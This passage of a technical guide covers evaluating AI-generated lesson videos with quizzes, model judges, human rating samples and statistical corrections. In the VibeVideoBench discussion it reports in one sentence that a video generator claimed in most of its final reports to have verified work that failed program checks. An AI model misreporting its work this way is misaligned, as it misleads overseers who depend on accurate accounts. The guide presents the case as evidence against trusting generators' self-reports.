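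The student model scored 23.8% before seeing any slides. The best set of slides raised its score by 5.5 points, and four of the ten sets lowered it, by up to 2.5 points. Some of those drops may be due to chance or a limit of the student model. In a separate test of four student models, one set of slides raised the scores of three by 4 to 5 points and slightly lowered the score of the smallest. A 30-person pilot ranked three of the slide-making systems in the same order as the model had, which would happen by chance one time in six.

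The study also compares learning with scores from three language models, which rated every set of slides for accuracy and for teaching design. Across the ten systems, learning gain has a correlation of about 0.21 with the accuracy score and 0.64 with the teaching design score, based on the published averages. The 95% interval for the second correlation is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.90, because there are only ten systems. GPT-5.4's slides had the highest accuracy score but only the fourth-largest learning gain, so an accuracy score can't replace a test of learning.

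The approach doesn't transfer easily to the interest-rate lesson, because every current model knows about interest rates.

### Damaged talks and screened viewers

In *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of automatic scores with what people learn. They assembled 140 talks, averaging 7.8 minutes, about 20 papers on language processing and machine learning. Each paper had one human-made conference talk and six generated versions with deliberate flaws. Two versions had flawed content, such as missing background or steps in the wrong order. Three had flawed delivery, with difficult parts rushed, narration out of step with the slides, or slides too crowded or too empty. The last had flaws in both content and delivery.

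To write the questions, Mondal and colleagues identified the contributions that ten recent papers attributed to each paper, and kept those that several of them mentioned. They ended up with about 14 questions per paper, 36% of them testing recall and the rest reasoning. Viewers first had to answer at least seven of ten questions about the background to a paper, without help and without having seen the paper. Of 35 recruits, 24 qualified.

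Three viewers watched each video and answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference from the paper. The viewers also rated how difficult the question was to answer from the video and how much effort it took, both from 1 to 5. The usefulness of a video for one question is

u = s × (1 − d) × (1 − e),

where s is the mark and d and e are the difficulty and effort ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaging over viewers and questions gives the usefulness of the video.

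The formula penalises effort heavily. A fully correct answer with middling difficulty and effort scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a half-right answer that felt easy scores 0.5. Learning often takes effort, so an assessor who cares mainly about results should report the marks separately.

The viewers agreed well with one another (alpha 0.68), much better than the experts who rated teaching videos for EduPanel. But they didn't answer the questions before watching, so their scores may partly reflect what they already knew. They may also have learned from other versions of the same talk that they had already watched. Avoiding this would have required 21 different viewers for each paper (three for each of seven videos), out of a pool of 24.

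### How EffectivePresentationScorer works

Mondal and colleagues then built EffectivePresentationScorer to predict these usefulness scores without viewers. It samples one frame per second, uses a model to describe each frame in text, and aligns the descriptions with the narration. Most later steps work from this combined text.

For each question, a search program finds the passages of the paper closest in meaning. GPT-4o then uses only those passages to break the answer into claims, noting which claims depend on others. For example, the answer to "Why does this method work on new data?" might need three claims: what the method trains on, what this changes in the model, and why the change helps with new data. Separate prompts then check four things.

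- Presence: does the video state the claim?
- Faithfulness: does the video's version match the paper, without exaggerating or dropping a condition?
- Order: does each claim come after the ones it depends on?
- Delivery: does the video spend enough time on the claim, give a reason for it, and show something relevant at that moment?

A program also uses pitch, loudness and tempo to estimate how lively the narrator sounds. In the total, presence is weighted 0.30, faithfulness 0.25, order 0.20, delivery 0.15 and liveliness 0.10. Each question takes seven or eight model calls, so a ten-question quiz takes 70 to 80 per video.

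The table shows how well each method ranked the versions of a talk compared with the usefulness scores from viewers.

| Method | Tau, recall questions | Tau, reasoning questions | Pairs ranked correctly, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffectivePresentationScorer | 0.58 | 0.53 | 76% |
| PresentQuiz | 0.46 | 0.31 | 59% |
| GPT-4o answers from transcript and frames | 0.49 | 0.28 | 56% |
| GPT-4o answers from transcript | 0.47 | 0.25 | 54% |
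| GPT-4o rates usefulness directly | 0.45 | 0.26 | 55% |

An ordinary quiz does nearly as well as the scorer on recall questions, but on reasoning questions it identifies the more useful of two versions only slightly more often than chance. A model can often answer correctly from a talk that leaves out a step, because it can fill in the step itself.

The scorer's lead is probably real but may be smaller on ordinary videos. It checks for missing claims, bad order, rushed explanations and mismatched pictures, which are largely the faults the researchers planted. They also chose its weights to match viewers' scores on a quarter of the videos. The gap was much narrower on 30 lecture-style videos, where the scorer reached a tau of 0.54 and an earlier metric called LecEval reached 0.47.

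The reported 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56 for the 0.53 figure also looks too narrow. With seven videos per paper, swapping one pair changes a paper's tau by almost 0.1. An interval that narrow over 20 papers would require nearly the same number of ranking errors on every paper.

Even so, the scorer assesses generated talks more believably than PresentQuiz does. On five papers, it scored talks from Zhu and colleagues' system at 0.82 for stating the necessary claims, close to the 0.86 for human talks. For reasoning overall, the generated talks scored 0.43 and the human talks 0.83. The generated talks mentioned the right things but often failed to explain them, which fits people's preference for the authors' versions.

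### Would a transcript earn the same score?

Adding frames to the transcript raised GPT-4o's tau on reasoning questions from 0.25 to 0.28. With a Gemini 3 model and a Qwen model, tau rose from 0.27 to 0.32, but the share of pairs in the right order fell from 55% to 46% and from 51% to 46%. It is therefore unclear whether the frames helped.

These figures compare only rankings, so the frames could have improved the models' answers without changing which talk scored higher. Still, the figures suggest that when a model takes this kind of quiz, its scores rank narrated slide talks about as well from the transcript alone as with the frames included. An assessor who already has PresentQuiz scores for a batch should run the same questions on the transcripts. If the scores hardly change, the quiz tested the script rather than the visuals.

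The small gain doesn't show that the pictures are unimportant to human viewers. The questions came from written papers, and a narrator usually says aloud what such questions ask about. The model may also have already known some of the answers, since the evaluation didn't test what it could answer without the talk. Finally, a crowded slide or a rushed explanation makes a person lose track of the argument but hardly affects a model, which can process all the words at any speed.

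TeachQuiz shows how much quiz scores depend on the questions. Gemini scored 22 to 27 when given only the lines of text from the Code2Video lessons, 72 to 77 with only the animations, and 80 to 86 with both. Those lines are much shorter than a full narration, and the questions deliberately emphasise visual reasoning, so the animations' advantage partly reflects the design of the quiz. In the interest-rate lesson, viewers could answer "What does the central bank do when inflation is high?" from the script alone, but they would need the picture to answer "In which year on the chart did inflation start to fall?" if the narrator never mentions the year.

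### Objections to using a quiz

A quiz can only measure what its questions cover. When Mondal and colleagues checked about 60 of their generated questions by hand, they found 88% to 91% sound. The rest were ambiguous, left out a necessary condition or relied on steps that the paper didn't spell out. A subject teacher can catch most of these flaws in an hour. It also helps to remove questions that nearly everyone answers correctly before watching, since those questions can't show much gain.

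A developer who knows the test questions can produce lessons that teach the answers and little else. *QuizCram* (2021) found a narrow benefit from a tool that organises lecture viewing around questions. The day after studying, people who used it did significantly better on the questions built into the videos, but not on the course's unit exam. Keeping the scoring questions from the generator and writing new ones for each round limits the problem.

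Viewers may also remember a sentence without understanding it. Wu and colleagues tested this by following each lesson with new problems. Their student model correctly answered 32% to 42% of problems with the same structure as the lesson's examples, but only 11% to 16% of those that required applying the rules more broadly. Quizzes for human viewers should include both types and score them separately, because an average would hide the difference.

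None of the video quizzes described here tested memory weeks later, and Mondal and colleagues leave retention to future work. An assessor can test it by inviting the viewers back after a week and giving them different questions on the same ideas, which is straightforward but expensive. Some viewers won't return, and those who found the lesson confusing may be the most likely to drop out, so the assessor should compare the first-day scores of those who come back with those of the rest.

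The human samples are also small, with eight viewers for each kind of video in the *Code2Video* study and three for each talk in Mondal's. Results for a single video are therefore much less certain than averages over many videos.

Some faults don't affect learning enough for a quiz to detect them. Most viewers could answer every question despite subtitles that arrive 1.5 seconds late, although a deaf viewer might not. A chart label that is wrong for three seconds may not change any answers. Both faults still need correcting, so file checks and measurements are needed even when quiz results are good.

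### Applying the method to the unexplained idea

Fault (d) is where a human quiz is most useful. The lesson relies on the real interest rate without explaining it. "Which interest rate affects borrowing decisions?" wouldn't reveal the problem, because viewers can repeat the phrase "the real interest rate" from the narration. A better question gives them a case to work out:

A central bank raises its rate from 4% to 5%, while expected inflation rises from 2% to 4%. What happens to the real cost of borrowing?

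The real rate falls from about 2% to 1%, so borrowing becomes cheaper. Someone who hasn't understood the idea will probably say it becomes more expensive. Asking viewers for the two real rates shows whether they reached the right answer by guessing.

The viewers should be fifteen-year-olds who can subtract percentages but can't answer the question before watching. Screening them as Mondal and colleagues did could hide a missing explanation, because people who already know the background don't need it. For the same reason, their study may understate how much missing background hurts beginners.

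The assessor can then show the original lesson to 30 pupils and a version with a 20-second explanation to another 30. Suppose 9 pupils answer correctly after the original and 21 after the revised version. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 63. This is strong evidence that the missing explanation matters. A model taking the same quiz would probably answer correctly after both versions.

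EffectivePresentationScorer could also miss the fault, because it takes its claims from the source, which may not explain the idea either. In Mondal and colleagues' screening procedure, a model lists the 8 to 15 concepts that readers of a paper must already know. To catch the fault, an assessor could make such a list for the lesson's source, cross out what a fifteen-year-old has already studied, and check whether the narration explains the rest. In the researchers' tests, the scorer identified 78% of the cases in which viewers' comments indicated missing background, and 82% of its own comments about missing background matched a viewer's. A language model sorted both sets of comments into categories, so these figures need checking by hand before anyone relies on them.

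## Dividing the work between models and human reviewers

Watching 500 eight-minute lessons once takes a person 67 hours, not counting the time to write comments or run quizzes. Programs and automated judges can take over part of this work. How much depends on the criterion, so an assessor has to decide who or what checks each one.

### Assigning each criterion

The assessor can take the criteria one at a time:

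1. If a program can measure the quality or check it by comparing files, use the program.
2. If words and numbers contain all the evidence, try a text-only judge. If the evidence is in the picture or the sound, try a multimodal judge that receives it.
3. Have at least three people rate a random sample of lessons without seeing the judge's scores, and compare judge–human with human–human agreement on that criterion. Plant known faults to find out how many the judge misses.
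4. Compare the cost of the judge's misses with the cost of a human check.

In step 3, combining the human ratings into one score can hide disagreement among the raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers judges of code summaries and similar texts, found that model judges often appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree and researchers pool their ratings into one label. An assessor should therefore also calculate agreement separately for the lessons that divided the raters. If people disagree about most lessons, the criterion probably needs rewriting before people or models apply it.

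For step 4, let f be the share of lessons with the fault, m₁ and m₂ the chances that the judge and a person miss it, C the cost of a miss and H the cost of one human check. Having a person check every lesson is worthwhile if

f × (m₁ − m₂) × C > H.

Suppose 5% of lessons contain a factual error, and the judge misses 60% of these errors while a teacher misses 20%. If correcting a published error costs $1,000, the teacher's check saves an average of 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.2) × $1,000 = $20 per lesson, so it is worth paying $6 for. At the same rates, the check saves only $1 per lesson if the fault is a crowded slide that costs $50 to fix later. These figures are invented, but the planted faults give the actual miss rates, m₁ and m₂, and the random sample gives a rough value for the fault rate, f.

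Diao and colleagues used a similar division of work in *VibeVideoBench*. Programs checked properties such as duration, frame rate and audible sound. Judges then answered about 54 yes-or-no questions per video, each tagged with the channel needed to answer it, before scoring general quality. They could answer "unknown" and were told not to treat a claim made in the video as evidence. The generators' own reports were also poor evidence, since 10 of 14 GPT-6 Astra videos that failed a program check came with a final report that the model had verified its work.

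For the interest-rate lesson, the division could look like this, assuming that the source files are available.

| What to check | Method for every lesson | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle lag (c), reading speed, loudness, silence | Program | Set the limits |
| Axis labels (a) | Program compares each label with its data | Confirm the mismatches |
| Narration against charts (b) | Text-only judge compares each sentence with the plotted values | Confirm the mismatches |
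| Facts | Text-only judge compares each claim with the source | A teacher reads every script |
| Legibility and layout | Text recognition, then a multimodal judge on still frames | Look at the lowest-scoring lessons |
| Skipped or wrong words | Speech recognition | Listen at each difference |
| How natural the voice sounds | None | Listen to a random sample |
| Unexplained ideas (d) | Text-only judge with a list of required concepts | Write the list; quiz pupils on a sample |
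| Overall teaching quality | Judge, for the average only | Rate a random sample |

A teacher can read the 1,200-word script in about five minutes, which is quicker than watching the lesson. Without source files, finding faults (a) and (b) would depend on a multimodal judge. People should then look at every chart until tests with planted faults show that the judge finds such errors, especially since EduPanel's judge was least accurate on criteria that need the picture.

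The judge can also reduce the number of lessons that people compare. In the Teaching Monster Challenge, the judge reviewed the lessons first, followed by paid raters and then an expert panel.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ratings

In the last row of the table, people rate only some lessons, but the assessor wants the average quality of all of them. A judge that is too generous would give the wrong average, however many lessons it scored. Control variates, a standard statistical method, corrects this by using the judge's scores only to adjust the human average:

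corrected average = human average in the sample − α × (judge average in the sample − judge average for all lessons).

α is the sample covariance of human and judge scores divided by the sample variance of the judge's scores. Suppose people rate 50 of 500 lessons and give them an average of 3.8. The judge gives those 50 an average of 4.3 and all 500 an average of 4.1, which suggests that the sampled lessons are better than average. If α is 0.6, the corrected average is 3.8 − 0.6 × (4.3 − 4.1) = 3.68. If the judge scored every lesson one point too high, the corrected average would be the same, because the extra point cancels out in the subtraction.

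Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, applied this method to comparisons between chatbots. With the best choice of α, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of 1 − r², where r is the correlation between human and judge scores. If judge scores are plentiful, n human ratings are then as precise as n ÷ (1 − r²) ratings without a judge. With judge scores for only N lessons, the figure is

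n ÷ (1 − r²(1 − n ÷ N)).

The table shows the results of both formulas for 50 human ratings. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for the average, assuming human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

| Correlation r | Worth with unlimited judge scores | Worth with 500 judged lessons | Margin of error, 500 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 50 ratings | 50 ratings | ±0.22 |
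| 0.2 | 52 | 52 | ±0.22 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 65 | ±0.20 |
| 0.8 | 139 | 118 | ±0.14 |

At r = 0.8, the human ratings are worth up to 2.8 times their number, but at r = 0.2 they are worth only 1.04 times. A weak video judge therefore saves almost no human work, even if it scores thousands of lessons. In *TheoremExplainAgent*, GPT-4o's accuracy scores correlated with people's at about 0.14, which would add the equivalent of one human rating to every 50. Savings can be modest on text too. Zhou's group saved up to 12.2% of human ratings with ready-made judges and up to 24.8% after training the judges further on human ratings. These savings correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50.

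### Why high agreement doesn't remove the need for correction

Prediction-powered inference extends the same idea from averages to other estimates and to significance tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to work out when it helps. Arawjo recommends a judge with an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using one with an r² below 0.2 (about 0.45). Each generator or version compared needs at least 15 human ratings, and preferably 30.

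In these simulations, significance tests on uncorrected judge scores from 1 to 5 produced false findings most often when judge–human agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which most papers would call excellent. This can happen because a judge may rank items well and still slightly favour one group. If it adds 0.1 points to every lesson with long explanations, and one generator writes longer explanations than another, this bias will look like a real difference between the generators after enough lessons. The false difference is easier to detect when the judge's scores are more consistent.

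Arawjo illustrates the opposite error with simulated data in which a judge rewards length. A change to an AI tool for practising job interviews makes its written feedback shorter and better, with a true gain of 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's scores show no gain (−0.08 points), although their agreement with the human ratings is 0.83. Correction with 15 human ratings for each version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). For lessons, this matters most when the assessor compares two generators with different styles.

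Pass-or-fail verdicts need a slightly different correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases it on two rates from a human-checked sample: the share of good items that the judge passes (s) and the share of bad items that it fails (t). If the judge passes a share p of all lessons, the standard estimate of the true share of good lessons is

(p + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1).

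If a judge passes 95% of good lessons (s = 0.95), rejects 40% of bad ones (t = 0.40), and passes 90% of lessons overall, the estimated share of good lessons is about 86%. If s + t is close to 1, the judge passes good and bad lessons at nearly the same rate, and the estimate becomes too unstable to use. Even with a better judge, rating a sample by hand and ignoring the judge sometimes gives a more precise estimate.

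These corrections can show that 14% of the lessons are bad, but they don't correct the scores of individual lessons, so they can't identify which ones.

### What the human sample has to look like

The correction assumes that people rate a random sample of the same lessons the judge scored. If they rate only the low-scoring lessons, their ratings don't show how the judge errs on the rest. Reviewing low-scoring lessons is still a sensible way to find faults, but the assessor should leave those ratings out of the calculation and draw a separate random sample for it.

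To compare two generators on the same topics, people should rate both generators' lessons on each sampled topic. The judge must use the same model, prompt and inputs throughout. Lessons used to improve its prompt can't be part of the sample, because the judge will probably do better on them than on new ones. According to Arawjo, even informally changing the prompt after looking at a few disagreements breaks this rule.

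What the corrected average measures also depends on who rates the sample. If economics teachers do, it estimates how economics teachers would rate the whole batch, not how much a fifteen-year-old would learn from it.

### A judge calibrated on students' ratings

Human ratings can also help improve a judge's prompt. *ReVAgent* (November 2026) had 45 students from a data structures and algorithms course rate 60 generated videos and 10 online teaching videos. The students gave 1,577 sets of ratings covering six qualities, including legibility, clarity of reasoning and how well they felt they understood the video. The paper used 38 of the videos to refine the judge's prompt, 12 to choose the final version and 20 to test it. No family of problems appeared in more than one group. The prompt included examples that students had rated, and the model itself, Qwen3.8-27B, didn't change.

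The judge predicts the students' mean scores from the problem statement and 24 evenly spaced frames. The paper describes no audio input. On the 20 held-out videos, the judge's average error was 4.48 points out of 100 (0.22 out of 5), and Spearman's rho was 0.64, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.84. Rho was only 0.39 on the 38 videos used to refine the prompt, so chance probably affects these figures a good deal.

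The small error is less impressive because the students gave the held-out videos an average of 89 out of 100. A rule that gave every video an 89 might also have had a small error, but the paper doesn't report how widely the ratings varied. The researchers then used the judge on much worse videos, including some sets with averages between 22 and 50. The students' ratings were mostly high, so they provide little evidence of the judge's accuracy on low-scoring videos.

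A correlation of 0.64 would save some human work, since 50 human ratings from a batch of 500 lessons would be as informative as about 79 without the judge. But this judge would be bad at finding the errors in the interest-rate lesson. It gets 24 frames from eight minutes of video, or one every 20 seconds, so the wrong axis label has only a 15% chance of appearing in one of them. Without sound or a transcript, it also can't detect that the narration says "rises" while the line falls.

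### Adding more judges

*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested whether combining several judges makes up for the unreliability of one, using written answers to questions about short videos. Several models that were given the videos reviewed each answer, and GPT-4o gave the final score based on their reviews. The paper compared these scores with those from a debate between text-only models that had the correct answers.

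GPT-4o agreed more closely with the debate on its own than after reading the other reviews. Its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, reached 0.60 on the best category of question without the reviews and 0.43 with them. One of the weaker models, Video-LLaVA, had a kappa close to zero and gave nearly everything a 4. Using only the judges that had done well on each category didn't improve the results overall either.

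The comparison favours GPT-4o because it also took part in the debate, so the reference may share its tendencies. The study used no human ratings. It also tests whether a strong judge can ignore bad advice, which is different from averaging independent scores.

Averaging has a limit of its own. Suppose k judges have errors of equal variance σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at φ. The variance of their average error is

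σ² × (φ + (1 − φ) ÷ k).

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. If three judges receive the same 64 frames and none of the frames shows the wrong axis label, all three will miss the error, and averaging their scores won't correct for it.

Under the same assumption, a panel of k judges is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average φ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The panel was therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding any number of similar models would not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right. The majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model on one set of sentences, but 6.5 and 2.5 points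 less accurate on the other two.

Kohli identified the best model using the answers, which an assessor wouldn't have without a human-rated sample. Some of the shared errors may also come from ambiguous sentences on which people disagreed. But other recent tests on text gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones and that changing the model family or the prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges was not reliably better than the best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings.

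Asking the same model to vote several times is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that five votes from the small Qwen3-1.7B model raised its accuracy on one test from 46.3% to only 48.2%, because it made almost the same errors every time.

The best evidence on video with sound is more favourable to combining judges. In *VibeVideoBench*, averaging the scores of three judge panels helped, mainly by separating lessons that a single panel scored the same. The best single panel gave equal scores to 46% of the pairs on which people had a preference, while the averaged scores tied on only 6%. With ties left out, both agreed with people on 73.3% of pairs. If a tie counts as half right, the averaged scores reach about 72% and no single panel exceeds 67%.

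Disagreement between judges can also show which lessons need a human reviewer. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) has three models score transcripts from lecture videos and accepts the average only if their scores lie within one point of each other. The rule is easy to apply and catches some doubtful scores, but it can't catch errors that all three models make. It also never rejects an average if the models give only 4s and 5s.

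### Letting experts see the judge's scores

A judge can advise reviewers instead of replacing them. Dong and colleagues tested this with the twelve experts who had scored twelve teaching videos for EduPanel. After scoring the videos alone, the experts saw the judge's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and eight of the twelve experts improved.

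The trial had no control group that rated the videos again without AI, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from thinking about the videos a second time. The improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points, when measured against references based only on the experts' original scores, without the judge's comments. Agreement among the experts rose from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as separate evidence that the judge helps experts to be consistent, but agreement would also rise if the experts all moved towards the same wrong score.

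To see whether experts would notice bad advice, the researchers replaced some of the judge's scores with false ones at least two points away. They had warned the experts that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The experts marked clear disagreement with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

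If one in ten of a judge's scores were wrong by this much, experts would flag about 13% of all scores at these rates. Only a third of the flagged scores would be wrong, and the experts would miss more than half of the wrong ones.

The experts changed their own scores for 21% of ratings where the judge's score was false and 17% where it was correct. When the judge's score was false, only about one in six changes moved towards it. The false scores therefore did little damage, probably in part because the experts had already committed to their own.

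People who see the model's answer first may be influenced by it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled text on subjective questions. Those who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but didn't work faster. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model hadn't changed.

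*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, tries to limit the judge's influence on reviewers by making them choose a label themselves instead of approving the judge's, but they still see its suggestion. For ratings that will validate or correct a judge, it is safer to have people record their own score before they see anything from the model, as in the EduPanel trial. The assessor should use those first scores for the calculation and the later comments for finding faults.

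### When to test the judge again

The agreement measured between a judge model and human reviewers applies only to that model, prompt, set of inputs and kind of lesson. If only the model changes, the old human ratings and planted faults remain valid, so the assessor can run the new model on the same lessons and repeat the comparison without taking more of the reviewers' time.

A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models on text and found no significant improvement in any of nine comparisons. Moving from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one test, but on another it fell from 60% to 53%, which could be due to chance. All these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results don't predict what upgrading to a leading model would do.

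The test also has to match the decision the scores will be used for. In *MSBench* (2026), which evaluates generated videos with several shots, two judge models ranked the video generators almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. Scores for single videos depended more on the choice of judge, especially scores for physical plausibility. Changing the judge may therefore leave a ranking of generators intact but require a new pass mark for individual lessons. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so it helps to request a fixed version, as Dong and colleagues did, and to record that version with every score.

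If the lessons change, people have to rate some of the new ones, because a judge tested on animated charts may do badly on a presenter at a whiteboard. A new language affects the speech recognition, the voice and the subtitle limits as well as the judge. An overall agreement figure can hide a weakness in one language when most of the tasks are in another, as in *VibeVideoBench*, where 209 of the 239 tasks are in English and 30 in Chinese. A new audience requires new raters or quiz-takers and a new list of ideas to explain, even if the videos stay the same.

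Gradual changes are harder to notice. To check for them, the assessor can have people rate 30 random lessons from each new batch, then use those ratings to re-estimate r and correct the average. With 30 lessons, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85, so one low result may be due to chance. If r stays low over several batches, the assessor should stop relying on the judge for that criterion and have people rate more lessons until a revised judge passes on a new sample.
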